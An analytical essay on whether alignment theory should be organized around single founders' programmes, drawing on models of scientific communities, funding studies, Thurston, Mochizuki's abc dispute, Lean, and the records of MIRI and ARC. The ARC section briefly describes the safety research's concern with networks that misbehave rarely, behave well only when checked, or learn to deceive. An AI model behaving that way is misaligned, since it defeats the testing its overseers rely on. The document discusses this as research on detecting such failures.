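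In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the responsible bacterium well. About three decades later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the hypothesis, and they later won a Nobel Prize for it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case in 2010 to ask whether a scientific community can be too well informed.

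In Zollman's model, each doctor chooses between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The doctors don't know whether the new treatment is slightly better or slightly worse. In every round, each doctor gives the treatment they prefer to 1,000 patients, sees the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and updates by Bayes' rule. Once all the doctors prefer the old treatment, nobody tests the new one, so they never discover their mistake. In about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients, the better treatment succeeds fewer than 500 times. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of such batches can persuade all the doctors to abandon the new treatment at once. Zollman found that doctors arranged in a ring, each seeing only two neighbours' results, identified the better treatment more slowly but more often.

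Stubbornness had a similar effect. If the doctors started with strong opinions, a few kept testing the new treatment after disappointing results, and the community then did best when everyone shared all their results. But doctors who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs a variety of views for a while but must then be able to reach agreement.

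*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model over a much wider range of settings. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%, where only about 5% of batches are misleading. The advantage also shrank in large communities. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% treatment, the fully connected community was right in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds, while the ring was right in every run but took 1,977.

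So limited communication helps only when researchers are few, samples are small and the rival theories are hard to tell apart. Alignment theory seems to fit this description, because its programmes are small and hard to compare. But Zollman's doctors receive new evidence every round, while theorists such as Altair have no experiments to learn from. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which model. They do mention an experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better on harder search problems.

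Rosenstock and colleagues also recommend that researchers keep investigating a theory that looks unpromising, or insist on more evidence before they settle on one, rather than ignore good data. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), researchers who often try the other option do better when they communicate more. These results favour several committed founders who read each other over several founders whose work nobody can follow. But the founders' commitment must have limits. *Let's not agree to disagree*, which combines existing models with a new simulation, argues that science can get at least some of the benefits of stubbornness with fewer drawbacks, and that useful stubbornness still includes being willing to change one's mind.

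*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024) generalizes Zollman's conclusion, covering formal models, case studies and experiments on groups. It finds that many apparently different arrangements, including individual inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks, all succeed because they keep several solutions under consideration while the group moves toward a consensus. A field of single-architect programmes will certainly have variety, but it is less clear that it can reach consensus, because founders who judge their own results have no shared test for when to stop.

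### Recognition, shared errors and the cost of learning

Kitcher's argument requires that the field can recognize a right answer, and the example of the ten chemists shows how much depends on this. Suppose six do crystallography and four build models, and the field adopts the crystallographers' answer unless it recognizes that the model builders are right. If it never recognizes this, the four model builders' work is wasted, and the field gets the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 57% if all ten had done crystallography. The split is better than having everybody do crystallography only if the field recognizes a correct model at least a third of the time. How likely the field is to do so matters more here than the exact shape of the curves, and Yudkowsky and Christiano would presumably disagree about it. Yudkowsky thinks the field cannot recognize real progress, so he would put the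 chance much lower, while Christiano would put it much higher because he thinks checking work is usually much easier than producing it.

In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, scientists always see the true importance of a square they visit. Alexander and colleagues point out that mavericks could do badly if scientists sometimes published wrong values, because a maverick would avoid a peak that somebody had already visited and misjudged. In alignment theory, the equivalent would be a good idea that other researchers avoid because one founder tried it and wrongly dismissed it.

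Assuming that at most one method can succeed also makes splitting the effort look better, because model building is then most useful exactly when crystallography cannot work. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the best split is 7/3, and the chance of an answer is 61% instead of 71%. If both rest on a shared assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, the original figures fall by half, to 36% for the 6/4 split and 29% for crystallography alone.

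A shared assumption also changes which other methods are worth staffing. Suppose a third method has a ceiling of only 10% but does not need the doubtful assumption, and that still only one of the three can succeed. If the assumption were certain, moving one model builder to the third method would lose 3.2 percentage points and gain 2.6, but when it is in doubt, the move loses only 1.6 points and still gains 2.6. A funder who suspects that the leading alignment programmes share a mistake therefore has a reason to support a less promising programme that avoids it.

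Finally, researchers in these models lose no time when they change direction. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another and stresses the importance of well-planned training. Suppose all ten chemists are newcomers who must spend half of their funding period learning whichever method they join, so that ten people do the work of five. Crystallography alone then has a 47% chance of success, and the best split, seven and three, has a 50% chance. The advantage of splitting falls from 14 percentage points to 3. Modular problems would restore part of that advantage because they require less training.

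## Studies of star scientists and teams, and two cases from mathematics

Kitcher's chemists all have equal standing, but a real field has leaders whom other people follow or avoid. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin used the deaths of leading scientists to measure their effect on their fields. Of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, they identified 452 who had died while still active in research. They used an algorithm that finds articles on closely related subjects to mark out small subfields around each of these stars' papers, then compared them with similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

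After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the subfield. Researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and these extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The extra papers also drew on different earlier work, so the newcomers were not just continuing the star's work.

Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on grant panels when they died, so most were probably not blocking rivals directly. The economists concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Even after a star's death, fewer outsiders entered the field when the star's collaborators edited journals, sat on grant panels, or formed a close-knit group.

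Stars also help the people around them. In an earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the collaborators of 112 stars who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and stayed down.

Whether a field publishes more or less after losing its leader therefore depends on how many outsiders it has. Suppose a subfield produces 100 papers a year, 25 of them by the star's collaborators. With the percentages above, after the star dies the collaborators publish 5 fewer papers a year and outsiders publish 6 more. If the collaborators write 95 of the 100, their output falls by 19 and the outsiders' rises by less than one. A three-person programme such as Kosoy's is much closer to the second case. Biology also has thousands of trained people in neighbouring subfields who already have salaries and laboratories, while a mathematician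 who wants to enter alignment theory usually has to find a funder first.

The stars died at an average age of about 61, when most of their subfields were well established. The study is therefore better evidence about how long one person should dominate a field than about whether a field needs such a person to get started. It also gives funders a reason to pay outsiders to work on a founder's topic while the founder is still active.

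### Long grants for chosen people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research, supports people for five years at a time, often renews their appointments and urges them to take risks. The main grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles, require scientists to define their deliverables in advance, and are harder to renew after a failure. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. Because HHMI picks exceptional people, they weighted the NIH group to resemble the HHMI investigators as they were before their appointments, then compared how each group's output changed.

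HHMI support raised the number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by an estimated 96%. HHMI investigators also moved into new lines of research and had more flops, as one would expect of people taking risks.

The research blog Nintil thinks the effect may be too good to be true and doubts that HHMI's approach would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay himself has said it is unclear how well the approach scales. In a later survey, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, and most of the effects were small. Myers and Tham suspect that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do. Answers about hypothetical grants are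 weak evidence of how people would behave over five years, but HHMI's appointments also brought money and prestige, so the HHMI comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from patience.

HHMI had a further advantage over alignment funders, because its candidates had already produced results that other biologists could judge, and a panel could judge them again after five years. Patience is less risky when the funder can tell at the end whether the research succeeded. An alignment founder with tenure or a record in another branch of mathematics comes closest to an HHMI investigator, but that record is evidence of mathematical ability and doesn't show whether the founder has the right idea about alignment.

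Grant size is a separate question. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money over more people, and in much of the empirical work, returns stopped growing or diminished as grants got larger. In Kitcher's terms, ordinary science seems to be mostly on the curve with diminishing returns. But their evidence comes largely from established fields, where even a small grant supports somebody who already has a job and colleagues. A grant that cannot pay for a programme's second or third researcher may be below any threshold that matters. The review is therefore a good reason to try several alignment groups of five before giving one group fifty people, though it gives little reason to split a group of three.

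### Who scores a new idea, and who leads a team

Funders depend on evaluators, and specialist evaluators may favour their own kind of work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a leading research university. They assigned evaluators to proposals at random so that evaluators could not choose work they expected to like. Each of the 142 evaluators scored 15 proposals, giving 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs.

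Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which is the opposite of favouritism. They also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Boudreau and his colleagues thought that people's limited ability to assess new ideas explained this pattern better than self-interest or random noise did.

*Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) suggests the opposite about novelty. The study examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference lists. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Manuscripts that were otherwise conventional also did better, by 16.3 points. The two results are compatible if reviewers like novelty when the work is finished and they can connect it to what they already know.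 A founder's proposal is usually unfinished and hard for reviewers to connect to what they know.

Specialists' tendency to give lower scores to proposals in their own area makes it harder for a funder to compare alignment programmes. If every proposal goes to a specialist in its area, they all lose roughly the same number of points and the ranking may not change. But if one programme has a few expert readers outside it and another has none, a strict specialist may score the first and a more generous non-specialist the second. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding qualified readers when it commissioned a review of MIRI's papers. In a field this small, the specialists may also be the founder's collaborators or rivals, and Boudreau's result, which comes from a large university, doesn't show how they would score.

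The nearest measure of a founder's dominance within a team is the share of members who play leading roles. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, called this share the L-ratio and estimated it for 16,397,750 papers. A team of six with one leader, for example, has a ratio of 0.17. Hierarchical teams, which have low ratios, produced less novelty, more often developed existing ideas, and got more citations in the short term but had less influence in the long term. The same held when one person worked in different teams of the same size. Hierarchy also raised the output of the people at the top and lowered it for those beneath them, which may matter to a mathematician deciding whether to join a founder.

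However, *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of scientific teams in East Asia, notes that research on hierarchy and innovation reaches opposite conclusions depending on how it defines leadership. Flat teams look more disruptive when leadership includes management, supervision and coordination as well as conceiving the research. An alignment architect's special power is over the concepts, which doesn't require supervising anyone. Xu's result may therefore fit a laboratory with a domineering head better than a group where one person supplies the definitions and the others work independently.

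The usual measure of disruption also has a weakness that matters for private frameworks. It is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only the references. With values of 6, 2 and 2, D is 0.4. A paper scores highly if later researchers stop citing what came before it. That may mean it replaced the earlier work, but a founder whose ten followers cite only the founder also scores a perfect 1, as long as nobody else cites the founder's references. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, and Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that missing references of this kind explain much of a widely reported decline in disruptive science. Their criticism concerns the trend over time and does not overturn Xu's comparison of teams,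 but nobody should use this index to decide whether an isolated programme is a breakthrough.

### Thurston empties one field and fills another

The work of William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, drove people out of one field and later drew them into another. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalled his early research on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. The subject was popular when he began, but he rapidly proved some dramatic theorems, including one that shows which spaces admit a foliation, and within a couple of years people were leaving. Mathematicians advised students to stay away because Thurston was cleaning the subject out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

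He blamed his papers rather than a lack of interesting questions. They relied on background that the young subject had not yet standardized, so newcomers found them hard to get into. He had also assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to build careers on.

He worked differently when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. His geometrization conjecture holds that one can cut any closed three-dimensional space, in a standard way, into pieces that each have one of eight uniform geometries. In the late 1970s he proved it for a large class of spaces called Haken manifolds. Few topologists were then comfortable with hyperbolic geometry, the richest of the eight, so he put much of his effort into teaching people to think about it. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.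 He was also slow to publish proofs that he knew how to write, which left room for others to find their own proofs and get the credit.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained in 1993 that Thurston announced results without giving enough detail, and that the missing proof was holding back other researchers. Thurston's essay was a reply to them, so he had a motive to present his approach as a success. Later events support him, though. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the whole conjecture, using a technique developed by Richard Hamilton that had little to do with Thurston's own proof. The papers were terse and Perelman soon withdrew from mathematics, but several teams worked out the details within about three years. They could do so because Thurston's conjecture was by then a shared problem, stated in terms that many geometers knew.

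Thurston supplied the concepts and the central problem, but other mathematicians decided whether a proof was good. His work on geometrization therefore passes the first two of the three tests for a single-architect programme and fails the third. An alignment founder could imitate him by writing expository notes and leaving some good problems to other people. This takes time away from proving theorems, and a funder who counts theorems would see it as a slowdown.

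### Mochizuki's disputed step

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. He claimed that they proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c in which the numbers share no factors, and it compares c with the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. In 3 + 125 = 128, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, much smaller than 128. The conjecture says that c is rarely much larger than this product. More precisely, for any ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have c greater than the product raised to the power 1 + ε.

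The papers were long, used a lot of new terminology, and depended on years of Mochizuki's earlier work. In November 2012 the mathematician and blogger O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof counts only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's duty. Five years later Peter Woit of Columbia University described the difficulty of checking the proof in a blog post, *Latest on abc*. A reader had to work through nearly 500 pages to reach the main theorem, Theorem 3.11 of the third paper. The theorem took five and a half pages to state, and its proof consisted of little more than a statement that it followed from the definitions. A few people close to Mochizuki said they understood the proof, but they had little success explaining it to anyone else.

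Two prominent German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then reported a serious defect in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, the inequality from which the abc conjecture is supposed to follow.

The step calculates the size of one object in two ways. The direct calculation gives a number, −|log(q)|, and the indirect one gives a range of possible values, none above −|log(Θ)|. The dispute is over whether the direct answer lies within that range. If it does, then −|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|, the inequality Mochizuki needs.

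Scholze and Stix looked at how the argument matches up several copies of the real number line. Following the matches one way multiplies everything by (1² + 2² + … + n²)/n, where n is a whole number set by the construction, and following them the other way multiplies by 1. For n = 10 the first factor is 38.5, and it grows roughly as n². The correction needed to make the two routes agree would be so large that the inequality could no longer prove the conjecture. Mochizuki replied that they had treated things as identical when the theory must keep them apart.

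A journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020, while he was its chief editor, and published them in 2021. In another post titled *Latest on abc*, written when the acceptance was announced, Woit quotes Scholze as saying that his judgment had not changed. Woit also quotes Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had spent years trying to verify the proof and thought that opinion in the field had barely moved since 2018. In 2023 a Japanese entrepreneur offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in the theory.

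Kedlaya later joined the most serious outside attempt to resolve the dispute. Project LANA is a group of just over ten people who want to formalize the mathematics behind IUT in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its core members also include Hoshi, who has worked on the theory, and Johan Commelin, who had led a major Lean project. They began meeting intensively in February 2025 and soon ran into a difficulty, which they called the "wall", in the disputed step.

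Project LANA (2026) gave no verdict in its interim report, published in July. Its members agree with Scholze and Stix that the matches are inconsistent and that repairing them would ruin the inequality. But they think Mochizuki's intended argument avoids those matches, because it compares two quantities on the same side of his construction. That argument depends instead on a proof that two particular maps, built in different ways, can be made to agree. The group found this "not manifestly false" but could not prove it. Many, but not all, members think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalize, though they allow that they may have misunderstood it.

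Preparing the argument for a computer was already useful. Mochizuki relies on certain objects being "linked", meaning that an isomorphism (a structure-preserving match) exists between them. The LANA members point out that any two objects of this kind are isomorphic, so a link in that sense always exists and proves nothing. The word needs a more precise definition before the argument can be written in Lean. After fourteen years of argument, the group had at least reduced the dispute to an equation that both sides can discuss.

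Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, welcomes Lean but wants it mainly for communication. He considers the logic of his theory simple and hopes code will convince people his papers did not. He divides the work into five stages, has reached the early part of the first, and expects his own group will have to write the outline code for the first two. He says the existing code already successfully records the logic of the final portion. The LANA members are more cautious because the code still contains many black boxes. If one of these assumes the disputed step, the computer can confirm only that the inequality follows from that step, and nobody doubts that it does.

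According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most mathematicians regard the abc conjecture as open, and few experts still want to discuss it in public. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto who finds many of IUT's concepts useful, is organizing an international research year in 2027–28 for work on related geometry outside the disputed theory. A failed proof would not make every idea in IUT worthless, but a mathematician has to study the theory for a long time to find out which are worth keeping.

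### What a computer-checked proof can settle

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The check does not depend on the author's reputation or on whether any human understands the argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, written with the company's model Claude. The next day the organizations behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran it through several independently written checkers, since any one program may have bugs. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes that mathematicians still have no conventional explanation of the argument to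 read.

Specialists have therefore endorsed a proof after one day even though nobody can read it, while Mochizuki's proof has divided them for fourteen years. The Riemann Hypothesis can be stated briefly in terms that Mathlib already defines and people have already checked. Once people confirm that the code states the right hypothesis, the computer can check the 17 million lines.

The abc conjecture is just as easy to state, so if somebody produced a complete Lean proof of it, with no unproved assumptions, Scholze could accept the result without learning any of IUT's definitions. A Lean proof of Corollary 3.12 alone would settle less, because its statement uses Mochizuki's own objects, and somebody would have to check that the code defines them as his papers do. Failing to formalize the proof would settle nothing, since the reason might be a gap in the argument or in the formalizers' understanding.

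In 2020, Scholze had lingering doubts about a theorem central to his own new approach to geometry, so he publicly challenged others to verify it. Commelin's team did so in Lean, making only minor corrections, although they didn't fully understand the proof when they started. Scholze, who founded the approach, had identified the step he trusted least and stated it precisely enough for strangers to test.

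Lean does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

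Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A definition that is too strict is more dangerous. Suppose a theorist unknowingly defines a "corrigible agent" by conditions that contradict each other. No agent satisfies them, so Lean will accept a proof that every corrigible agent is safe. It will also accept a proof that every corrigible agent is dangerous, but the theorist may never think to try that.

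Formal proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 290 of them with Lean code. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, which had no Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena reports that in around 38 of the manuscripts with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

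As checking proofs gets easier, checking definitions makes up more of the remaining work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of the code. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He thought the best evidence for them was that the proof worked. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have left the list incomplete, making the theorem false.

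Alignment theorists can hope for that kind of support when a definition leads to a theorem about something that people already understand. But unlike the abc conjecture, their most important claims, such as "This system will reliably do what people intend", have no agreed mathematical form. The founder's definitions are an attempt to supply one. Because those definitions are part of the final claim, outsiders have to understand them however thoroughly the proof has been checked.

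If proofs become easy to produce, a private framework could even become harder to judge. A founder using a model like OpenAI's might produce several hundred correct theorems in a month, all about objects that matter only if the founder is right. Funders who now treat a steady flow of theorems as a sign of progress would need another sign.

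## Three theory groups founded on one researcher's ideas: MIRI, ARC and the learning-theoretic agenda

Thurston and Mochizuki both worked in fields with many experts who could judge their work and did not depend on them for a salary or a research problem. Alignment theory has few such experts, so the histories of its founder-led groups are some of the only direct evidence of how founder-led programmes in the field turn out. MIRI, ARC and Kosoy's group, which pursues the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA), all have public records going back several years. The useful things to know about each group are what the founder planned, who joined, what they produced, who outside the group used it, and what happened when the founder changed course or left.

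### MIRI and logical induction

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy recalled that MIRI was at first just Yudkowsky, who began talking about the risks of AI in 2000. He had thought that a more intelligent system would also be more moral, but he changed his mind, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and good reasoning. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main work.

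The best-known result of that period is "logical induction", which Scott Garrabrant published in 2016 with four colleagues, including Benson-Tilsen. It addresses a gap in probability theory. A standard Bayesian reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The definition of π determines every digit, so the reasoner must give the statement "the trillionth digit of π is 7" a probability of 0 or 1. A person who has not computed the digit would sensibly say 10%. Garrabrant and his colleagues wanted a standard for such probabilities that required them to improve as the reasoner gets more time to think.

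"Logical Induction" describes a market in which a reasoner posts daily prices between 0 and 1 for a growing list of mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time, which roughly means that the running time doesn't grow too fast. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

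Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit of π is 7" at 0.20, for digits too far along for it to compute in time. A trader who sells 1,000 shares in these statements takes in 200 and later pays out about 100, as long as the digits are as evenly spread as they seem to be. The trader could repeat this to make any amount of money, so a logical inductor's prices have to move toward 0.10, even if nobody tells it that the digits look random.

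Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Their algorithm limits each trader's budget, pools all the traders into one, and looks for prices at which the pooled trader has almost nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. The algorithm is far too slow to run in practice, and its guarantees mostly concern the long run, so nobody uses it for forecasting.

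Other theorists have used logical induction, though, without needing to share Yudkowsky's views about AI. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with MIRI's Abram Demski on a related theory of how agents with limited computing power should make decisions. Kosoy produced a more general version of logical induction, which *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor), presents as a step toward their own theory. Yudkowsky's programme had made the problem prominent, but people he had recruited produced its most reusable answer, which is about as close to a modular result as agent foundations has come.

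In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to looking for entirely new low-level foundations for optimization, and for parts of cognition that people could see clearly as cognition, according to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). It left most of this work unpublished. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results, and in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) it announced that it was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, the version posted on LessWrong, quotes Soares, then executive director, as writing that the research had "largely failed", in the sense that "neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope in it" to keep it as their main focus.

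So MIRI measured success by how much hope Yudkowsky and Soares had. To their credit, they dropped their framework in under four years and admitted it publicly, which people often worry founders cannot do. A committee might have taken longer. But outsiders had seen too little of the work to rescue a good part of it or learn which assumption had been wrong, so MIRI's failure will save very little time for anyone else looking for new foundations for optimization.

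The cutback applied to the directions from 2017, while MIRI continued its older work on agent foundations on a smaller scale. The public research that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a way to describe an agent's choices, and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism. Both came from researchers with their own directions. Soares complained in 2023 that the efforts of people with their own visions do not combine, and he may have been describing his own organization, among others.

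MIRI's leaders said they would put everything into any idea that seemed to offer significant hope. They did not find one, and by 2024 they had given policy and public communication a higher priority than research. Kosoy told Petillo that this was because MIRI's leaders expected dangerous AI too soon for the theory to be ready. MIRI still lists Sam Eisenstat, Benya Fallenstein and Max Harms as researchers, but it lists many more people who work on communications, governance and operations. A mathematician who joined in 2015 to work on agent foundations would have seen it stop being MIRI's main project within two years.

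### ARC and the search for heuristic arguments

Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and for most of its history its central idea has been the "heuristic argument". A heuristic argument gives the best estimate from whatever people have noticed so far, whereas a proof has to cover every case. It treats things as independent until somebody points out a connection.

Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, we would expect about 6,247 pairs below one million. But if n is odd then n + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and for similar effects of divisibility by 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to 8,248. The true number is 8,169, so the heuristic estimate is within 1%, even though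 nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

Christiano wants arguments like this about neural networks, mainly because the worst failures may be too rare to show up in testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take around 10¹⁸ inputs to find a single case, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately. Developers could then train the network to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe without ever having seen it fail.

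The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause produces all three, such as the model deciding to misbehave, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. ARC responds that wherever a simple heuristic argument goes wrong, a better one exists that includes the connection, and that a computer might be able to find it. The explanation could be as long as the network itself, but people would not need to understand it, because a separate algorithm would use it to produce the estimate.

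Christiano stopped working on this full-time, and by April 2024 he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body (NIST, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, 2024). Jacob Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory and had worked on language models at OpenAI, led ARC in his absence. MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from a training programme for alignment researchers, lists him as executive director. ARC said in one job advertisement that it had four permanent members and up to three temporary ones, who mostly worked independently and spent about a quarter of their time collaborating.

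The research sped up anyway. A staff member who first came as an intern in 2022 wrote in *Competing with sampling* that progress in 2025 was the fastest since then, and credited a narrower goal. ARC now wants to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does. Its "matching sampling principle" holds that every network architecture has an estimator that can match sampling's accuracy in the same computing time, given the network's weights and an explanation not much longer than the weights.

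The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which means it may not assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives 1,048,576 possible combinations. A crude argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 combinations tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. The rule is meant for models that may behave well only when people are checking, though its estimate here looks absurd. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator should change its estimate only when given that explanation.

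ARC's first statement of the principle was flawed because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the estimator to do well on a random question from a family of questions about the network. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on its researchers' strong opinions about what qualifies. Until it has one, outsiders can check ARC's algorithms but will have to ask ARC whether an algorithm counts as mechanistic.

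### A theorem about random networks, and a public contest

In May 2026 the group published its main result so far. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network) with random weights. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs, a bell curve in many dimensions. Without running any inputs through the network, it then calculates, layer by layer, the means, the covariances and some higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

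For a network with n neurons per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The best of the new algorithms takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with network width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the algorithms outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They did especially well on rare events.

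A random network, however, has no learned behaviour to explain. ARC has also reported progress on trained networks with two layers, but these are far simpler than language models. The theorem holds for a fixed depth, and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning contests, warns that the methods break down as depth grows. The result shows that a method can beat sampling without running any samples, but not that anyone can do so for a network that has learned to deceive people.

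A specialist can check this work without any opinion about alignment, and ARC has tried to use that. Its earlier conjecture had already attracted Dunbar and Aaronson. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on ARC's estimation algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Scores decide most of the contest, but ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in another for the methods ARC thinks most improve understanding. ARC is less interested in entries that rely on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimized by language models, which a contest judged on scores alone might well have attracted. The drawback is that anyone who wants this part of the money must learn which methods ARC prefers.

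The problems that ARC can most easily share with outsiders are also the furthest from alignment, judging by *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* by Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC. Winer writes that estimation problems are easy to hand out, since one academic can try transformers while another tries Turing machines. Other parts of the agenda are much less developed. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe the structure in a network's weights, and Winer says continued failure there would be a "huge red flag". ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but Winer says nobody has turned this into a precise conjecture. He adds that ARC has recently spent very little time on what an AI should be aligned to.

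### What happened when Christiano left and came back

Under Hilton, ARC changed its main goal, published faster, and opened part of its work to outsiders, though AI tools for mathematics also improved a great deal over the same period. Christiano stayed partly involved. He and Hilton are the joint senior authors of the 2026 paper, whose method goes back to an appendix that Christiano and two colleagues wrote in 2022. ARC's record therefore shows that a founder can hand over management and cut back his hours without the research stalling, but it doesn't show what would happen if he stopped contributing ideas.

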